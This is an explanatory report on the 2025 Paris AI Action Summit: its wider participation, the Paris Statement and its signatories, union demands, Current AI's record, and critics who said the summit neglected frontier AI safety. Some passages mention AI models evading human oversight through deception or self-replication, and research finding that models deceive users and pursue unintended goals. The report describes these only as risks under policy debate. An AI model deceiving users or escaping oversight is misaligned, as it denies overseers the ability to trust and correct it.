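# The Paris AI Action Summit of 2025: wider participation and the dispute over safety

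## What the Paris summit was and what it agreed

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence that began in Britain in 2023, and by far the largest. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, counted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The summit produced a joint text, the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" (the Paris Statement), which had about 60 signatories, not including the United States and the United Kingdom.

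Some critics said afterwards that the organisers had invited many more people without giving them much influence. Others said the summit had neglected AI safety, which in this debate means work on severe risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Those risks include AI helping people build weapons and loss of control, when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Both complaints rest on a comparison with the two earlier summits.

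### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government held the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and deliberately kept it small. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that Matt Clifford, who helped to plan it, expected about 100 people. Ministers, company heads, academics and civil society (organised groups outside government and business) were to get roughly equal shares of the places. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes 46 universities, institutes and civil society groups, but no trade unions. Among the 46 are the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, two of the better-known critics of AI's present-day harms.

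Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in endorsing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned bias, privacy, the digital divide and help for developing countries, so the Bletchley and Paris summits differed more in emphasis than in vocabulary. The Bletchley summit also produced the plan for a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. That review became the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out shortly before the Paris summit.

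South Korea and the UK ran the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed one text, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed another the next day. China took part in the talks but did not sign the ministers' text, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. The ministers said that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deception or self-replication. They also agreed to draft proposals on shared risk thresholds before the French summit. A risk threshold is a level of risk beyond which a developer or government agrees that a model must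 not be built or released without further safeguards.

Sixteen companies had accepted a version of the same idea a day earlier, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic among them, along with Mistral of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that four more joined later.

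The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents. It obliges each company to do roughly the following:

1. Assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would count as intolerable unless the company mitigates them, and monitor how close the model is to crossing one.
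3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold.
4. If no safeguard can do that, agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework setting all this out before the Paris summit. The companies choose the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments where they think it appropriate. They may define a threshold by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or where people will use the model, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

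### How France changed the format

The word "safety" had already dropped out of the title in 2024, when the hosts called the second meeting simply the AI Seoul Summit. The French government put "action" in. CSIS read this as a turn towards the adoption of AI and towards optimism about it, which was also the tone of President Emmanuel Macron's speeches. India became co-chair. According to the French presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Indian representatives sat on the steering committee and in all five working groups, and co-chaired the group on governance. More than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part in those groups from the summer of 2024. Each group had its own subject:

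- Public-interest AI, meaning data, models and tools built as shared goods and not mainly for profit.
- The future of work, including ways to measure what AI does to jobs.
- Innovation and culture, a broad heading that took in business adoption, copyright and energy use.
- Trust in AI, which covered safety and security together with disinformation and discrimination.
- Global governance. The French organisers pointed out that seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none.

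So work on severe risks was now part of one of the five streams. Before the summit, Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* said that trust was "no longer the central pillar". But the French presidency said the trust group would still look at serious risks from malicious use, and that the summit would be a chance to take stock of the companies' voluntary commitments.

The summit's two official days ended a week of events that included a scientific conference on 6 and 7 February, followed by a cultural weekend. On 10 February a large forum opened at the Grand Palais, and heads of state and government met there the next day. CSIS put the number of side events at about 100 over roughly ten days. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reports some 100 preparatory events around the world and, separately, more than 100 alongside the summit itself.

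| Summit | Attendance | Signatories | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 100 people | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Declaration on frontier AI risks; plan for an international scientific review |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Online session for leaders, then a ministers' meeting with companies and civil society | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 countries and the EU | Frontier AI Safety Commitments by 16 companies; plan to develop shared risk thresholds |
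| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Paris Statement; public-interest AI platform |

### The Paris Statement

The Statement is non-binding. The copy that Digital Watch (2025) published has six paragraphs and a footnote that limits the Statement to civil uses of AI, as at the earlier summits.

In the first two paragraphs the signatories describe the gathering, commit themselves to "science, solutions" and "policy standards", and call for help to developing countries in building their own AI capacity. The third paragraph is the longest. It begins with a roll-call of existing initiatives, from the United Nations and UNESCO to the African Union and the G7, and then sets out six priorities:

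- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- innovation without market concentration;
- good effects on work and labour markets;
- sustainability "for people and the planet";
- better-coordinated international governance.

Safety is here, as one adjective among seven.

The summit statement set out three actions. Founding members launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, which became the foundation Current AI. Digital Watch names nine countries as founders, including Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, Chile and India. The signatories welcomed an observatory of AI's energy consumption with the International Energy Agency, and noted that a summit had discussed the subject for the first time. They also proposed a network of observatories to improve knowledge of AI's effects on jobs. Only the first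 action created something with a budget and a purpose beyond study. CSIS judged the concrete actions "comparatively few" and saw no substantial commitments on the environment.

In the fourth paragraph, on governance, the signatories call for a "global reflection" that covers safety alongside human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. They also reaffirm support for two UN projects, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

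The fifth paragraph of the Statement covers "Trust and Safety" in three sentences. The signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on advancing both. They "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there", and promise to keep working on transparency and on risks to information integrity. "Note" is about the weakest verb in diplomacy, since it implies neither approval nor any intention to follow up. The signatories did not ask whether the companies had kept their promises, and they did not take up the shared thresholds that ministers had hoped to have proposals on by then. The paragraph contains nothing on weapons or loss of control, and the signatories did not mention the International AI Safety Report anywhere in the Statement.

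The Council of the European Union (2025) sent its members' delegations a near-final text on 7 February, and the safety paragraph in it is word for word the one that leaders adopted four days later, so last-minute bargaining did not change that wording. But a sentence on governance, "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", was replaced by a vaguer one in which participants take note of discussions elsewhere.

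In the sixth paragraph, the signatories look forward to other events, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum in Thailand. They do not list the next summit in their own series, although the French presidency announced as the Paris summit closed that India would host it.

### Who signed

Reports differ on the number of signatories. The official list from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), in *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, gave the same figures on the day. But Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported 61 countries, and CSIS counted 61 "countries and regional blocs". Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) listed 61 countries in addition to the EU and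 the African Union Commission.

Different versions of the list probably explain some of the variation in the counts. Digital Watch's list has 73 entries because it includes 15 organisations, such as UNESCO, the OECD, the European consumer body BEUC and the AI company Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. Late additions by a few governments could explain the rest. The figure of 58 states is the one backed by a government's list of names, and "about 60 signatories" is safe under nearly any way of counting.

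Most of the new signatories were European. Canada's list of the Paris signatories has 36 states that were not on the Bletchley list, and 21 of them are members of the EU, all 27 of which signed in Paris. The number of African signatories rose from three to seven, and Mexico, Uruguay, Thailand, Cambodia and Kazakhstan were also new. China signed, although it had not signed the ministers' text in Seoul. Six countries that signed at Bletchley did not sign in Paris: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The press paid little attention to the last four.

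### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused

Explaining why Britain had not signed the declaration, a spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" on national security, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. Two ministers repeated this explanation, Lord Vallance two weeks later in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2025), and Twycross (2025) in a letter in July. Both said that Britain agreed with much of the text. Twycross added that Britain had signed agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

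The objection fits the document, which contains nothing on national security. The restriction to civil uses doesn't explain that gap, because the Bletchley signatories had the same restriction and still wrote about biotechnology and cyber risk.

Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, doubted the British government's explanation for not signing. She told Computer Weekly that the government might be "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". A person close to the government called the wording "too restrictive", according to *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a news report carried by Unique Tokens, suggesting other objections that are hard to reconcile with the complaint that the text did too little. The minister responsible for AI told Figueiredo and Hersey only that there were parts "we didn't quite agree with". None of this shows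 that Britain acted to please Washington, but the official account looks incomplete, because a government that mostly agrees with a non-binding statement can usually sign it and say what is missing.

The evidence for why the United States refused to sign is mostly second-hand. CSIS reported that US officials disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Unique Tokens carried a report in which an official from a signatory country, who was present for the talks, also pointed to the language on multilateralism.

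Vice President JD Vance's speech to the leaders on 11 February is consistent with this. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) quotes him as saying "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" and that he would talk about AI opportunity instead. The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* introduced its transcript with his line that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and he criticized two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the data-protection regulation GDPR, for the costs they put on smaller firms. He said American AI must stay free of "ideological bias". He also warned other governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states, by which he appeared to mean China, as Hallam noted. He then left before the president of the European Commission,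 Ursula von der Leyen, began to speak.

Britain and the United States refused to sign for different reasons, though news coverage often grouped them together. Britain said the text was too thin on security. The Trump administration's reported complaint was about international coordination and inclusion, and its vice president had just told the summit that he had not come to discuss safety, so the American refusal was not a protest that the summit had neglected severe risks.

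### The money

At the Paris summit, governments and investors announced large investments in AI. Macron said that France had secured commitments of €109 billion for AI over the following years, mostly private money, and he advertised the country's nuclear electricity to companies that need power for data centres. Von der Leyen launched InvestAI, with a headline figure of €200 billion. According to CSIS, €150 billion of this was a pledge by the AI Champions initiative, a private coalition of more than 60 European companies and investors, and the Commission's own initiative added the other €50 billion.

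## The case for a broader summit, and the complaint that inclusion was shallow

Supporters of the French format argued that AI was already changing people's jobs, using a great deal of electricity, and working badly in most of the world's languages, yet few of the people affected had helped choose the subjects of the first two summits. They wanted those people to help set the agenda, and thought that talk of catastrophe had crowded them out.

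In *The Paris AI Summit*, written for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the turn away from existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and "especially, the future of work". They drew on *Power and Progress*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that AI will serve workers only if governments steer it, through antitrust action, incentives for tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and unions strong enough to influence how employers use AI. Tasioulas and colleagues added that governments would have to give up AI safety as the overarching rubric for regulation, presumably because safety testing doesn't cover who gains from AI. For example, a model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still put a call centre out of business.

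A more combative version appeared on the site of eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. The commentator called the shift from "speculative long-term risks" to jobs, innovation and the public good "a leap forward", and liked Vance's remark that governments should be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules, since such rules can keep smaller rivals out. Tasioulas and colleagues also took that point seriously, but said that anyone who worries about incumbents should also ask whether a few companies ought to dominate AI at all, and they doubted that the Trump administration would ask this.

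The eTrade for all commentary depends mostly on calling catastrophic risks "speculative", a description it gives no argument for and that researchers such as Bengio reject. The Oxford argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on how large those risks are. Someone could think them very serious and still want labour ministers and unions at the summit.

Another argument for wider participation is that people who live with a system may notice things its designers miss. Abhishek Singh, the official who organised India's follow-up summit, gave an example in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026). He described a film about women in the Indian state of Jharkhand who label images for an American company. One of them refuses to mark an insect as a pest, because she knows from the forest near her home that it eats only dying leaves, and her manager tells her off. A story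 from a film is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why a company might want to hear its labellers' opinions.

The complaint that the earlier summits crowded out present-day harms is only partly fair, since Bletchley included them. The complaint is strongest on labour, because the British government invited no unions.

Even people who liked the new agenda disagreed about the result. In *At the Paris AI Action Summit, the Global South rises*, editors at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, saw "a growing consensus" that AI should be innovative and "rooted in shared prosperity". That overstates the agreement, since the United States and Britain wouldn't sign the summit's statement. Tasioulas and colleagues called the summit a missed opportunity because the leading democracies left without a common approach to regulation and the EU seemed to be drifting towards the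 American approach.

### What the unions asked for and got

Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, spoke on the main stage on 10 February. Her federation represents more than 20 million workers in 150 countries. According to UNI Global Union's *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025), she shared a panel with the heads of Airbus, the staffing company Adecco and the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. She said that even modest forecasts had AI displacing many millions of people within five years, and she asked for ground rules set by governments and worked out by unions and employers through bargaining. Euronews (2025) reported her warning that inequality could reach an immoral level if affected workers had no part in the talks.

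Eric Manzi, speaking for the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), put more weight on law. In the ITUC's *AI Action Summit: Trade Union Rights Are Key To Technological Transformation*, he asks for stronger national and international regulation, and for safeguards against the unchecked use of algorithms to make employment decisions and monitor staff. The ITUC also wanted a binding International Labour Organization (ILO) convention on platform work, which people find through apps.

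A third speaker, Sonia Kgomo, came from much further down the supply chain. A former Facebook content moderator from Kenya, she represented African Tech Workers Rising, a group that UNI supports. UNI Global Union's *We're the unseen force behind AI* describes how the group's members label data and moderate disturbing content, often for eight to ten hours a day. They want living wages, safe conditions and union representation. They are perhaps the clearest example of people already affected by AI whom the first two summits had overlooked.

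Some French unions stayed outside and held a counter-summit in a theatre less than a kilometre from the Grand Palais. VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) reports that they complained about AI already in use. Sandrine Larizza, of the CGT union at the French unemployment service, said that generative AI now answered jobseekers' emails in place of staff, and that managers had used AI to cut staff numbers and speed up work. A few days earlier, the service had announced a partnership with Mistral. Marie Vairon, who leads a postal union, said that managers were testing about 40 AI projects on postal workers, and that a bot at the post office's bank already handled some 300,000 calls a month.

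The unions' most concrete gain was the Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work, which more than 70 employers signed. UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025) describes it as one of the summit's significant outcomes. The signatories committed to collective bargaining and consultation with unions, to training, and to better labour standards in the AI supply chain, which was Kgomo's subject. The pledge is close to what Hoffman had asked of employers but well short of what Manzi had asked of governments, and Hoffman herself said it was "not a replacement for regulation".

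The governments' contribution was the proposed network of job-market observatories. There appears to have been no public announcement since then that the network is running. Even a working network would study job losses, which was the least that governments could offer people who had asked for a say in them. Vance promised American workers "a seat at the table" in federal decisions on AI, a line that the eTrade for all commentator praised. Tasioulas and colleagues thought that talk of pro-worker AI would be unconvincing without concrete commitments to workers.

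### Current AI and its record

Current AI is the best test of whether the broader agenda produced anything, because it had money from the start and has had time to spend some of it. Its founder, Martin Tisné, was France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit. He also runs the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy.

*Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (MacArthur Foundation, 2025) lists seven core partners: the French government, Google, Salesforce, the AI Collaborative, and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. It also names nine partner countries, including France, and eleven "champions" from the technology industry. None of these lists includes a union or rights organisation. The backers did not explain how much, if anything, the other eight countries were paying, or how partners would share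 decisions. Current AI has since filled in some of the gaps, though getting organised took most of its first year. It announced an interim committee in May 2025 (Current AI, 2025), and Ayah Bdeir, who had led AI strategy at Mozilla, became chief executive in January 2026, with Tisné as chair.

Tisné explained the plan to Kahn (2025) in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*. He thought a shortage of data held back public-interest AI more than a shortage of computing power did. Much of the data that might help cure diseases, for instance, isn't on the internet, and governments often hold it in forms the public cannot easily use. Current AI would pay for new public datasets, small models for particular purposes, open-source tools, and audits of AI systems.

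The sums need separating, because "a $400 million foundation" can suggest $400 million in the bank:

- **Target:** $2.5 billion over five years.
- **Pledged:** $400 million at the launch. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, published in July 2026, still puts total commitments at just over $400 million.
- **Received:** no published total. The Next Web reports that the French government "seeded" the foundation with €100 million, which suggests that at least this part has arrived.
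- **Granted:** $3.2 million, in June 2026, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon.

Fundraising had therefore barely moved in 17 months. At a steady pace towards $2.5 billion, commitments would have reached about $700 million by then, although big donors rarely give steadily. The first grants came to less than 1% of the pledges. They paid for datasets in more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory in the Amazon, and software for auditing AI systems. These projects fit Tisné's plan fairly well, but as The Next Web describes them, none opens up the government data he had talked about.

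Current AI also builds things with partners. The best known is a handheld device made with Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology unit, which engineers demonstrated in February 2026. It runs without an internet connection and handles 22 Indian languages. Its main application is for people with impaired vision, who point it at something and ask a question aloud. Software on the device then works through these steps:

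1. A speech-recognition model turns the question into text.
2. A translation model puts the text into English.
3. A language model answers the English question, using a picture from the camera.
4. The translation model puts the answer back into the user's language, and another model reads it out.

In the demonstration, transcribed by Digital Watch, the device correctly named three brands of chocolate bar on a table. Bdeir said the two teams had built the prototype in five or six weeks. They could work that quickly because Bhashini had already done the hardest part. It had spent years sending translators to collect speech and text in languages with little digital material, and its systems were handling 15 million requests a day. Current AI made a useful contribution by supplying the hardware and helping to fit everything onto it, but the 22 languages are mostly India's achievement.

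By the summer the device was still a platform for developers. In June 2026 the partners opened a competition in which 20 teams would get kits to build on, with prizes of up to 8 million rupees, according to The Tribune's *Digital India BHASHINI Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch VYOMA innovation*. In July Current AI launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations, including Hugging Face and the MIT Media Lab, assembled in seven weeks. Neither Current AI nor its partners seem to have published what the device or the chatbot cost, so total spending must be higher than $3.2 million.

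Bdeir has defended the small grants by saying that scale "is not always the measure" and that to think otherwise is to see things as Big Tech does. That is reasonable for a project on Amazonian languages. It is harder to reconcile with her argument in February that a public alternative has no real chance unless it matches the financial scale and ambition of the dominant companies, a standard Current AI had barely begun to meet.

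### Attending, speaking and deciding

Many of the civil society groups that might have been expected to welcome the Paris agenda complained about their role in the summit. To judge these complaints, it is useful to distinguish between attending a summit, speaking at it and helping to decide its outcome.

| Group | Attended | Spoke | Helped to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes, as co-chair | Yes, from the steering committee down |
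| African governments | Yes | Yes | Some: seven signed and three became partners in Current AI |
| Latin American governments | A few | Little sign of it | Little: four signed and one became a partner in Current AI |
| Unions | Yes | Yes, on the main stage | Their demands are in the employers' pledge; no sign of a hand in the Statement |
| European and North American civil society | Yes | Some, mostly on smaller panels | Working groups consulted them; governments negotiated without them |
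| Global South civil society | Few | Very few | No sign of it |

Five days before the summit, Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI governance* (2025), an appeal organised by the French think tank, stated that nobody yet knew which organisations would take part or on what terms. More than 40 experts had signed it by then or soon after. One was a co-founder of Pause IA, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful models, so the complaint was not confined to people who wanted safety lower on the agenda. *AI Summit* (2025), from the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, also lists the cost of attending and "opaque invitation processes" as barriers. The digital-rights organisation Access Now attended, along with partners mostly based in the EU, but regretted in its statement on the summit that the organisers had invited so few groups from the Global South.

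Latin Americans felt this most. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital-rights group whose director attended, wrote in *AI Action Summit: A predictable but important event* that the region was "largely absent". It cited Derechos Digitales, another Latin American group, as saying that most representatives came from Europe and North America. TEDIC lists a dozen signatories of the Statement from Latin America and the Caribbean, including Argentina, Colombia and Peru. But the official list that Canada published includes only Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay, of the region's 33 countries, so the region was if anything less well represented than TEDIC thought.

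Africa did no better by that measure, with seven signatories out of 54 countries. In *The AI Action Summit 2025* (2025), the consultancy Dalberg nevertheless reported a "prominent role" for African nations, and TEDIC agreed that the African Union was notably present. Unlike Latin America, Africa had a regional body among the signatories and a follow-up summit of its own, in Kigali.

According to TEDIC, the panels on human rights were few, shallow and dominated by large technology companies. Amnesty International had already called civil society's role in the main agenda "wholly inadequate" in *Global/France* (2025), but this was a judgement of the programme rather than the discussions, since the summit was only about to open. ARTICLE 19 noted that speakers talked mostly about companies' use of AI and much less about governments' use of it in welfare, migration and policing, where some of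 the gravest harms to marginalised people occur.

By most of these accounts, investment filled the time. Müller and Spielkamp, the directors of the Berlin-based group AlgorithmWatch, attended the summit. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they welcomed Current AI and thought the environmental cost of AI was now a lasting subject of international politics. But they objected to the message that Europe needed "more and bigger AI" and that nuclear power would deal with the consequences. They also refused to join the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which the French government announced at the summit, because its members accepted no enforceable obligations. AlgorithmWatch and TEDIC each joined a coalition of more than 100 civil society groups instead. The declaration TEDIC signed calls for companies to phase out fossil fuels and for the public to see the environmental effects of AI infrastructure before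 anyone builds it.

A member of the summit's steering committee, writing for the non-profit Partnership on AI, described regular consultations in the working groups and open calls for ideas. This is some evidence that the organisers sought people's views, even though it comes from someone who helped run the process. TEDIC says that there was no prior consultation on the text of the Statement, and in *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* it adds that civil society was shut out of the negotiations. Both accounts can be true, since a government can collect ideas and then write the document alone.

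The timing supports TEDIC. EU governments had the near-final text three days before Hoffman spoke, so any influence unions and rights groups had on the Statement must have come earlier, through the working groups. Outsiders can't trace that influence because nobody had to record what happened to each suggestion.

Governments normally negotiate their own declarations, and a seat for every interested group would probably have made the text even vaguer. Renaissance Numérique's signatories wanted a permanent seat, but they also asked for something much more modest, a duty to respond, which would require organisers to report what they had done with the contributions they received. That would have left the final decision with governments while letting people judge whether the consultation was more than a formality.

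The AI Now Institute's directors, who were delegates in Paris, argued in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* that industry and governments were setting the terms of the AI race outside the summit, in closed-door conversations. The announcements give this argument some support. Macron advertised €109 billion in investment, more than 250 times what Current AI's backers had pledged. Even if unions and rights groups had voted on every word of the Paris Statement, they would have had no say in how investors spent the €109 billion.

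## The case that safety was neglected

On 11 February 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He thanked the French government for bringing people together but called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next summit to prioritize keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's security risks, and its effects on the economy.

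Amodei saw the matter as urgent because he expected AI systems to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. In a podcast interview that Manton Reece partly transcribed, he said that when people looked back in 2026 and 2027, some of those at the summit would "look like fools".

### Amodei's three points

Amodei said that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian countries could not use it to dominate the world militarily. He wanted governments to pay more attention to the supply chain, including chips and the equipment for making them. Hallam reported that France and India, the hosts of the summit Amodei was criticising, had secured China's signature on the joint text. They could not easily have done so if the text's main subject had been keeping ahead of China.

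Other safety advocates wanted more contact with China. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asked the French in *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025) to set aside time in the ministerial session for Chinese participants to share their safety practices. A government could restrict chip sales and negotiate on safety at the same time, but it probably could not do both in one declaration.

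On security, Amodei warned that AI could help non-state groups get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that powerful systems could act on their own. He said Anthropic's research had found that models can deceive their users and pursue goals in unintended ways, even after seemingly innocuous training. He welcomed the safety plans that companies had promised in Seoul, but he wanted governments to enforce transparency about them and to help measure the risks, partly through outside evaluators. This was a fairly modest request, since he did not ask governments to set risk thresholds themselves or to halt any model.

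Amodei's third point was close to the unions' position. He thought AI could bring the largest change to the global labour market in history, and he wanted governments to measure its effects and eventually make sure that everyone shared in the gains. Christy Hoffman had warned from the main stage a day earlier of mass displacement. She wanted unions to bargain over how employers use AI, but Amodei gave unions no role. The summit had partly met his request, because the proposed job-market observatories are much like the monitoring he described as a first step.

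Amodei did not complain in the statement that the organisers had invited too many countries or groups, so anyone who cites it against the broader format has to add that argument themselves.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in much of this. Smith (2025) gave its value as $183 billion that November. Limits on chip exports would hold back its Chinese competitors, and a duty to publish safety plans would be a small burden for a company that had published one in September 2023. Vance had told the summit to be suspicious when incumbents ask for safety rules. The blogger Zvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, answered that the biggest companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had opposed such rules, and that even Anthropic's support had been lukewarm. Amodei's interest is still a good reason to check whether people with no AI model to sell agreed with him, and on security several did.

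### The leaked draft and the other critics

Much of the criticism began before the summit. Transformer's *Leaked* published a full draft of the Paris Statement dated 30 January. Herbie Bradley, who used to work at the UK's AI Safety Institute, told the newsletter that the draft had nothing concrete on technical research or on governments testing AI systems. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit, thought the public-interest platform was promising and the energy observatory was an important step, but wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

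The harshest criticism came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. None of this changed the safety paragraph, which already had its final three sentences.

Bradley thought that the new US administration had no interest in signing such a text, and that Britain should strongly consider refusing if the US did. Davies, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, quotes Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, as saying afterwards that the text's weakness "led countries not to sign". Tegmark's account fits Britain's official explanation, but not the reported American objections.

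Yoshua Bengio was more measured. In a post that Zvi reproduced, he praised the discussions on health and the environment, but said that the major risks were close enough that leaders should take them much more seriously, and that the summit had missed the chance to do so.

In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk from the programme. Participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, and discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

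Ó hÉigeartaigh also found the discussion of present-day harms muted, as did ARTICLE 19 and TEDIC. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, complained that the declaration had no tools for holding technology companies accountable for harms, according to UKTN (2025). People who disagreed about which risks mattered most could therefore still agree that companies faced too little accountability.

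### What they had expected after Seoul

The Seoul summit had left particular tasks for Paris, and the critics could point to what was missing:

- Agreed risk thresholds. Governments announced none.
- A session where companies answered for their commitments. The Future of Life Institute had asked the hosts to collect the safety frameworks well in advance and publish them for scrutiny. Campos and Touzet reported that the programme included no follow-up from the companies.
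- A central place for the International AI Safety Report. Nearly 100 experts had worked on it and 30 countries had backed it.

The thresholds would have been the hardest to deliver. *AI risk thresholds*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, suggested starting with rough ones. Governments would watch for models with abilities such as replicating themselves, helping with biological synthesis, or altering and improving their own code. They would combine these criteria with a limit on the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act already used a figure of 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a US executive order had used 10^26. Experts would then turn the rough descriptions into measurable benchmarks where they could. The think tank pointed out that regulators in radiology and food safety had also set interim limits by expert judgement when data were scarce.

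Tegmark argued in a column by Parmy Olson that the summit should have turned the voluntary commitments into requirements for companies to test new systems before release and share the results. Leaders can promise such laws at a summit, but their legislatures would still have to pass them.

### What the companies did with their promises

Safety did come up in Paris. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, told Axios that "the right conversations are happening because the right people are here" (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*). Campos and Touzet, although critical of the main programme, said that the side events had shown progress in research on managing AI risks. Side events are a good place for researchers to compare results, but they put much less pressure on companies than having to explain themselves in front of ministers.

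The summit's defenders could also say that many companies had met the Seoul deadline anyway. Zvi, who thought the summit a disaster, wrote at the time that all the major Western developers had issued safety frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had published theirs only shortly before the summit, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. But xAI had marked every page "DRAFT" and listed the tests it would use without saying what scores would trigger safeguards. A week after the summit, a watchdog called The Midas Project concluded that companies had fallen short of their promises, according to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025).

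Another reply is that a stronger text would have made little difference, because summit declarations are not binding. Jordan Guiao, in *Is the Paris AI Declaration as vulnerable as the climate accord?*, called the Statement "merely a statement of intent, albeit a significant one". The Seoul commitments are a useful test of this reply because they were also voluntary and have been in place for more than two years.

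In December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published safety policies, compared with 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments. Nine of the 12 policies included capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. All three are central to the commitments, but only six companies had them all: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

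Some of the six then retreated. Seven outside reviewers who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did, the institute noted, although the Seoul text has no exception for competitors.

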